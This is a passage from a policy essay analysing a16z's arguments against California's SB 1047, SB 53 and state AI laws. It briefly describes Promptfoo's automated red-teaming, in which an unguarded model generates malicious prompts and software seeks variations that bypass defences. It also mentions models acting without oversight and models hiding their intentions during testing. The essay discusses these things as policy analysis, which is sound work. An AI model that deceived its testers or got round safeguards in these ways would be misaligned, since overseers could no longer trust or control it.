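Breaking into computers is an old kind of attack, so Midha's claim would still be true even in this case if "kind" is defined broadly enough. But the claim would not be very reassuring, because defences against known attacks might not stop one that used a new flaw. The ability to find new flaws would also help defenders who found them first, which supports his call for investment in defensive AI. Biological weapons differ because an attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as information.

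Midha conflated misuse with loss of control when he said models were unlikely to "autonomously go rogue to produce weapons of mass destruction". In misuse, the model helps a person who wants to do harm. In loss of control, the model does something harmful that nobody asked for, so there may be no malicious user for the police to pursue. His preference for security over safety addresses only misuse, but SB 1047 listed damage by models acting with little human oversight as a separate harm.

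He may still have been right that such an event is highly unlikely. Even the Assembly committee, which backed the bill, thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm of any kind. But the bill targeted models more powerful than any that existed, and Calvin compared its precautions to insuring a house that will probably never burn down. That argument holds even if the risk is small. To rebut it, Midha would have had to show that the danger was close to "non-existent", and he offered no evidence for that.

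### SB 53

After the veto, Wiener gave up on liability. "That didn't fly," he said in *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53*, by Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener (2025), where he called SB 1047 a liability law and its successor, SB 53, a transparency law. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish their full policy on catastrophic risk, though they may redact trade secrets. Smaller developers have lighter disclosure requirements.

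Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The statute replaced the undefined term "mass casualties" with a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and raised the property damage threshold to $1 billion. Large developers can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a small fraction of what SB 1047 would have allowed.

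SB 53 kept the whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the mandatory audits, the checks on customers of computing clusters and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and one of the podcast's hosts, asked whether a company could comply by announcing that it had no safety policy. Wiener said it could, but he expected embarrassment to deter nearly every company.

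SB 53 therefore met most of Midha's objections without adopting his remedy. It does not make developers liable for other people's modifications, and it leaves ordinary negligence claims unchanged. It is a poor test of his prediction that liability would drive developers out of California, because it omits the liability he objected to.

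## Regulating use instead of development: founders in 2024, the policy team in 2026

Midha wanted rules for high-risk applications and malicious users instead of liability for the makers of models. Other guests on a16z's podcasts made the same distinction, and by January 2026 the firm's policy team was defending the general principle that the law should punish harmful uses of AI but not regulate the development of models. The founders based their arguments on how people use models. The policy team added arguments about definitions, evidence and competition with China, some of which are much stronger than others.

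### Models as neutral tools

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, argued for regulating applications instead of models in *Safety in Numbers* (Midha and Mensch, 2023). The interview came out in December 2023, before SB 1047 was introduced, and AI + a16z replayed it in May 2024. Mensch called a language model a neutral mathematical tool, much like a programming language, which application makers build on for good or bad purposes. Nobody uses a model by itself, he said, so the application is "the one thing you want to regulate". Companies like Mistral would still have a reason to care about safety, because their customers would need controllable models and ways to measure compliance to obey the rules on applications.

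In the excerpt published with a16z's *Open Models (with Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (with Stefano Ermon)* (2024), he is quoted as saying the opposite: "So we should regulate the function, the mathematics behind it." The word "should" is probably a mistranscription of "shouldn't", since the sentence contradicts everything around it. The version that Midha, Mensch and Ermon (2024) posted on the firm's website under nearly the same title omits the sentence.

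Mensch's incentive works when an application maker has a business to protect, but it does not deter somebody who downloads an open-weight model and runs it directly to do harm. The comparison with programming languages also leaves out that a model can supply skill the user lacks, whereas a programmer has to bring the skill to a language.

Ian Webster, the founder of Promptfoo, drew on his experience leading work on Clyde, a chatbot on the chat platform Discord, where a one-in-a-million failure would happen hundreds of times. In a16z's *Democratizing Generative AI Red Teams* (2024), he explained that in his company's open-source testing tool, a model without safeguards writes malicious requests, and the software then searches for variations that get past the application's defences. Midha, citing Webster, said that over 30 percent of these scans found a critical vulnerability. The most common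 mistake with agents (models that can act through other software) was giving them tools or data without proper access control. Testing the model alone would not reveal this mistake, because it lies in how a company has connected the model.

Webster thought incidents of this kind were at least a thousand times more likely than the hypothetical ones at the model layer, and he called SB 1047 "mistargeted". Harris's name isn't in the episode's published notes, but he recorded the introduction, where he summed up Webster's case against regulating models.

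The scans are good evidence that application faults are common, but not that they are the worst. Two of Webster's examples were a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for a dollar and an airline's chatbot that committed the company to a refund. If a disaster at the model layer is a thousand times less likely (the "thousand" was Webster's guess) but does ten thousand times the damage, its expected damage is ten times greater.

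He also wanted each developer to choose how much risk to accept, with banks accepting less than meme generators. That is sensible when the losses fall on the company and its customers, but a company has less reason to reduce risks to strangers. When Midha asked about models capable enough to hide their intentions during testing, Webster said research on such dangers should be open but did not explain how an application developer would detect the problem.

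Webster had complained that only about five large labs had specialist teams for this work. OpenAI, one of those labs, later bought his company, Promptfoo, as Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* reported in March 2026. OpenAI said it would keep building the open-source project.

Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford and Together AI, was more cautious than either founder. He spoke on a February 2024 panel that the podcast replayed in April, and *Making the Most of Open Source AI* (Zemlin, Baker et al., 2024) summarises the discussion. Liang accepted that a user could probably get some help with disinformation or bioweapons from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. But the user might find the same information elsewhere, so he wanted to know how much risk the model added. He suggested that "maybe" regulation should apply further downstream,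 to spreading the disinformation or making the weapon. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation partly blamed his own side, saying that open-source communities are bad at explaining themselves to policymakers in simple terms.

### The policy team's case

In *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, released on 20 January 2026, a16z's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, questioned Martin Casado and the firm's chief legal and policy officer, Jai Ramaswamy. Ramaswamy, who has prosecuted criminal cases, began with computer crime. He said that writing malware is not a crime in itself, but sending it to compromise other people's computers is. The same code can help a company test its defences, so the federal hacking law punishes the harmful use. He thought AI models were similar, because nobody can separate good uses from bad ones while building a model.

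Casado argued that rules on development create "tremendous loopholes" because they have to describe the system, and AI has no single definition. He thought past definitions already looked silly. Ramaswamy expected a law written for language models to become irrelevant within about one generation of models. Both preferred to rely on laws that don't mention the technology. Bans on discrimination in lending and hiring, for example, apply whether or not a company uses AI. In their view, lawmakers should look for gaps in those laws and fill them.

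The point about definitions is overstated. SB 1047 and SB 53 identified models by training compute, which a developer can measure without deciding what counts as AI. Rules on particular uses of AI also need a definition, and only laws that apply regardless of the technology used avoid the problem.

Perault then asked why the way cars and airlines are regulated was the wrong model for AI. Casado replied that rules already apply to computers in aircraft because of where they are deployed, and that new rules for AI would require understanding what was new about the risk. But aviation rules cover design and testing before a plane carries passengers, so if they count as regulating use, that approach includes a good deal of precaution before anyone is hurt.

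The firm's reaction to Colorado's 2024 AI Act suggests that it mainly objects to this precaution. The act sorted systems by use and required businesses with high-risk uses to assess them for bias. Perault criticised it in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a September 2025 episode of a16z's main podcast. He preferred a proposal that would only have confirmed that using AI to break the state's anti-discrimination law was illegal. The slogan "use, not development" is therefore slightly misleading, because the firm prefers penalties after harm to duties beforehand.

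Perault was right that a startup without a lawyer would struggle to work out whether its product was high risk. But a job applicant rejected by a biased program may never find out why. Penalties deter only if someone discovers the violation, and an assessment is one way to do that.

### Marginal risk, and who would measure it

Casado's main condition for new rules is evidence of marginal risk, which amounts to

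marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm with the tools people already had.

He cited the early internet as a precedent. It brought new kinds of attack, and the countries that relied on it most became the most vulnerable, yet policymakers studied what had changed instead of stopping work on it. He also cited Dawn Song, a Berkeley security researcher, as saying that AI's marginal risk is still an open research question. Casado had shared a stage with her in December 2024, at an event that Brice (2024) covered in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*.

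It is right to judge a model against existing tools, as the final version of SB 1047 did by excluding harm from information that people could reasonably find elsewhere. But "we don't know" doesn't justify leaving the law as it is, because the unknown difference between a model and those tools may be large. Casado described current policy as an "equilibrium" between what good and bad actors can do, which lawmakers shouldn't disturb without a very good reason. But a new model can also disturb that equilibrium if it helps attackers more than defenders.

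Someone also has to collect the evidence. Before release, the developer usually controls who can test a model, and it has little commercial reason to look for results that would lead to regulation. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model thoroughly after release, but by then the developer can't recall it. SB 1047's mandatory tests would have produced some of the missing evidence, and SB 53's incident reports may still provide some. Perault, however, listed audits, impact assessments and disclosures triggered by compute thresholds among the ideas he said wouldn't protect people. The firm can reasonably ask for evidence before regulation, but the need for evidence is a reason to support testing requirements for the largest models.

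### Harm that cannot be undone

Perault told Torenberg that people often ask whether the firm only wants to deal with problems after they occur. He understood the worry but said this "is how our legal system is designed". He compared acting earlier to collecting information about someone, predicting that they might commit a crime, and taking action against them before they did.

SB 1047 is a poor match for the comparison to punishing a predicted crime. It would have made a company test its product, as governments already require of drug makers, and people don't generally consider that requirement a punishment. Penalties after the fact work well when the authorities can find the offender, the offender can pay and money can repair the damage. A startup with $10 million can pay only 2 percent of a $500 million loss, and a larger penalty wouldn't make it more careful. Money can't bring back people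 who die, and an attacker in another country may never face a court.

Neither man ruled out earlier action. Casado said he would support telling people not to use a method of development if somebody showed that the method itself was damaging. Perault called existing law a good place to start and "probably not where we end". They disagree with supporters of SB 1047 largely about how much evidence is needed before regulating. If the first convincing evidence is a catastrophe, a rule adopted afterward will come too late to prevent it.

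Ramaswamy's best answer was that people are bad at imagining risks in a vacuum. Nobody in 1998, he said, could have foreseen how social media would develop or written sensible rules for it. This is a good argument against detailed rules for harms that haven't happened, but a much weaker one against a duty to run tests and report incidents, because lawmakers can impose that duty without knowing what the tests will find.

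### Open-weight models and China

Casado believed that uncertainty about future rules was already doing damage. He said a venture capitalist had recently withdrawn an investment offer from a startup because of it, which would probably kill the company, and that engineers constantly asked about regulation when he tried to hire them. Ramaswamy put the number of state bills at 1,200. Casado's evidence is anecdotal, and most such bills never become law. Perault had said the previous September that, as far as he knew, none of the state bills the firm thought likely to pass that year had done so.

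The two men worried most about open-weight models. Casado estimated that about 80 percent of the startups that pitch to him with an open model use a Chinese one. He feared that a Chinese developer could withhold its largest model for six months before releasing it, leaving American startups permanently behind. Ramaswamy added that widely used Chinese models would spread Chinese values, and gave their treatment of Tiananmen Square as an example.

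Casado attributed much of the American lag to regulation and the fear of lawsuits, especially over copyright. He suspected that American labs trained their open models on synthetic data, generated by other models, so that nobody could extract protected images and sue. But he said it would be wrong to reduce the problem to regulation, and he offered a commercial explanation too. The leader in a technology usually sells a closed product, while the runner-up gives its product away to win users.

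The commercial explanation fits the facts better. SB 53 covers large developers whether or not they publish their weights, so it gives them little reason to prefer closed models. SB 1047's rules on modified copies might have given them one, but Newsom had vetoed the bill almost 16 months before the episode. Copyright is a more plausible deterrent, but it is existing law, and a policy of regulating use instead of development would not remove it.

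Casado made a stronger point about attempts to restrict open models. People had argued that publishing American models would help China, but Chinese developers took the lead in open models anyway.

### The Little Tech agenda and the federal roadmap

The firm announced its Little Tech agenda in July 2024. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, told Torenberg the main idea was that five people in a garage can't follow rules written for a company with a thousand compliance staff. Perault added that many of the companies a16z invests in have no general counsel. He joined the firm in November 2024 and said the agenda had made him notice that startups were missing from the policy discussions he attended.

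This helps explain why Wiener's assurances that SB 1047 would not cover startups had so little effect on a16z. Perault said that people often try to comfort him by promising that a proposal "just applies to three or five companies". He hears this as a prediction that only a few companies will ever build the most advanced models, while the firm wants startups to compete in building them. But Calvin's reply to Midha applies here too, since a startup that can afford to train such a model can afford to comply. The five people in the garage are a good reason to exempt small companies, but not frontier developers.

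McCune and Perault both said they did not oppose all regulation. They asked for more capacity in enforcement agencies, technical training for officials, and laws making clear that "the AI did it" is no defence. They also supported worker retraining and a public resource to give startups cheaper computing power and data. The firm's roadmap for federal legislation takes the same position. According to a16z's episode notes, one of the roadmap's core pillars is that existing criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law should apply when people or companies use AI to break the law, and that any new law should define the marginal risk and target the harm directly.

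Under that pillar, developers would have no duties beyond those the law already places on everyone. Perault said Congress should lead the regulation of development, but neither he nor McCune told Torenberg what duties it should impose. Perault discussed thresholds and disclosure further in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. The show's host, who takes AI risks seriously, was struck by how much the firm's outlook had in common with that of many people in AI safety, including a fear of concentrated power.

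### Congress and the states

Perault would give Congress authority over the national market and AI development, and leave states to police harmful conduct within their borders, mostly through criminal and consumer law. McCune said the firm did not want to preempt all state law, but he hoped a federal framework would also cover "how the models can be used", which would overlap with the area Perault had left to the states.

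Perault also thought the Constitution already limited state AI laws. Under the dormant commerce clause, courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. He thought some AI proposals would fail that test because of their cost to developers in other states. The Supreme Court's 2023 pork decision counts against this argument because it let California's rule stand even though farmers in other states bore much of the cost.

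In 2025 Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. McCune said critics had wrongly described it as a ban on all such laws, but also blamed its supporters for being badly organised. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's.

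Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. EPIC told the commission that the commission, too, lacked that power. Butler is right about the order, which can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a state's statute. But his objection doesn't apply to a16z's proposal, because the firm wants Congress to act, and Congress can preempt state law.

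Facing suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, Colorado replaced its AI law before any court had ruled. The governor signed the new law, which is based on notices to the public, in May 2026. EPIC complained that it removed many important safety and testing requirements.

In Congress, the leading proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their June draft and a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) said the draft would pre-empt state laws related to AI development.

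Their FRONTIER Act divides responsibility between the federal government and the states much as Perault would. It would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who deploy or use AI, and their protections for children.

On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed a version with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Broadband Breakfast noted ten days later that none of the past year's main federal attempts to override state AI laws had been a statute, and that Democrats were due to take control of the House in January. A floor would give a16z a national minimum but not the single standard it wants, since developers would still have to follow stricter state laws. Courts might also have to decide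 whether a state law that requires audits is more protective than a federal one that requires faster incident reports.
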